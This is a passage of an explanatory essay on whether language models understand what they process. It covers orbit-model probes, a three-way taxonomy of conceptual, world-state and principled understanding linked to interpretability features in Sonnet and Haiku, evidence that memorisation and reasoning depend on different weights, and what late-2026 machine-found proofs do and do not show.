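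Liu and colleagues call the ellipse method curve-fitting and count only the force-based method as scientific understanding. That seems too harsh, since Kepler's ellipse is a true and compact description that works for new planets, though it doesn't answer questions about forces. The probes show only that the force can be read from the activations. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test in which the model has to apply the force to a new task.

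All these orbit models are small and were trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues also briefly tested three large models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most answers were poor. The test covered five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

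### Three kinds of understanding

If a model can represent a board without using a general rule, or fit orbits without using forces, a yes-or-no question about understanding is too crude. Beckmann and Queloz start from a common view in philosophy that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects, and link each to a kind of mechanism.

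| Kind | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Concepts that together make up a fact, including facts that change | Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | The circles used for addition modulo 113 |

Single-token features fall below this scale, like memorised phrases. A feature for "follow", for example, connects at most several forms of one word. Most token-in-context features also fall below it, since they connect a word to the kind of text around it.

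Abstract features may reflect conceptual understanding. Beckmann and Queloz require such a feature to respond to the thing it represents in its various forms, respond most strongly only to that thing, and causally affect what the model does. The bridge feature meets these requirements fairly well, although the evidence for its causal role comes from steering at ten times its normal maximum. Sonnet's "brain sciences" feature was inactive in most passages on its subject, so it meets them less well than its label suggests.

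The other two kinds of understanding depend on connections between features, so no single feature could amount to either. Haiku's Texas features contribute to understanding the state of the world because Dallas features activate them and the model uses them to find Austin. Sonnet's addition feature is a small example of tracking a situation, since it represents what `bar` does in one particular program. The features Haiku uses for the last digits of a sum are part of something close to a principle. A shallow feature can also be part of a sophisticated mechanism, as the "rabbit" features were when Haiku planned a rhyme.

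Beckmann and Queloz describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. Some are general and some are very shallow, and the shallow ones can override the general ones. For example, researchers have found a circuit that handles the logic of an argument correctly, but models are still more likely to accept a valid argument that calls apples fruit than an equally valid one that calls them institutions, because knowledge of what apples are outweighs the circuit's effect.

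Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz also describe, found further evidence for the mixture. They looked for weights that matter on many inputs and weights that matter on only a few. Removing the second kind made a model much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning. Memorised text and more general mechanisms therefore depend, to some extent, on different weights in the same model. A good answer alone doesn't show which of them produced it, and Beckmann and Queloz see this as a reason to trust models less than people who show the same skill.

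### What models could do in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems built on language models had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Some of the systems' proofs had passed proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a formal proof.

These results are strong evidence against the view that such systems only recombine familiar phrases, because a proof that nobody had found can't have been in the training text. The octopus could fool A because A read sense into its replies, but a proof checker rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing the wording. The results also make out of date Beckmann and Queloz's 2025 judgement that models usually struggle to find new principles for unfamiliar problems.

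Success on very hard problems doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument about reference, because a formal proof is itself a string of symbols, and today's leading models learn from images and from tasks with checked answers as well as from text. Such success also doesn't rule out shallow mechanisms elsewhere in the same model.

The system that produces a proof may include many features, pages of written reasoning, a search through failed attempts and a program that checks the result. We can't infer from a correct proof which features contributed to it or what they respond to. A proof can be correct even if a feature labelled "proof by contradiction" responds only to the word "suppose".
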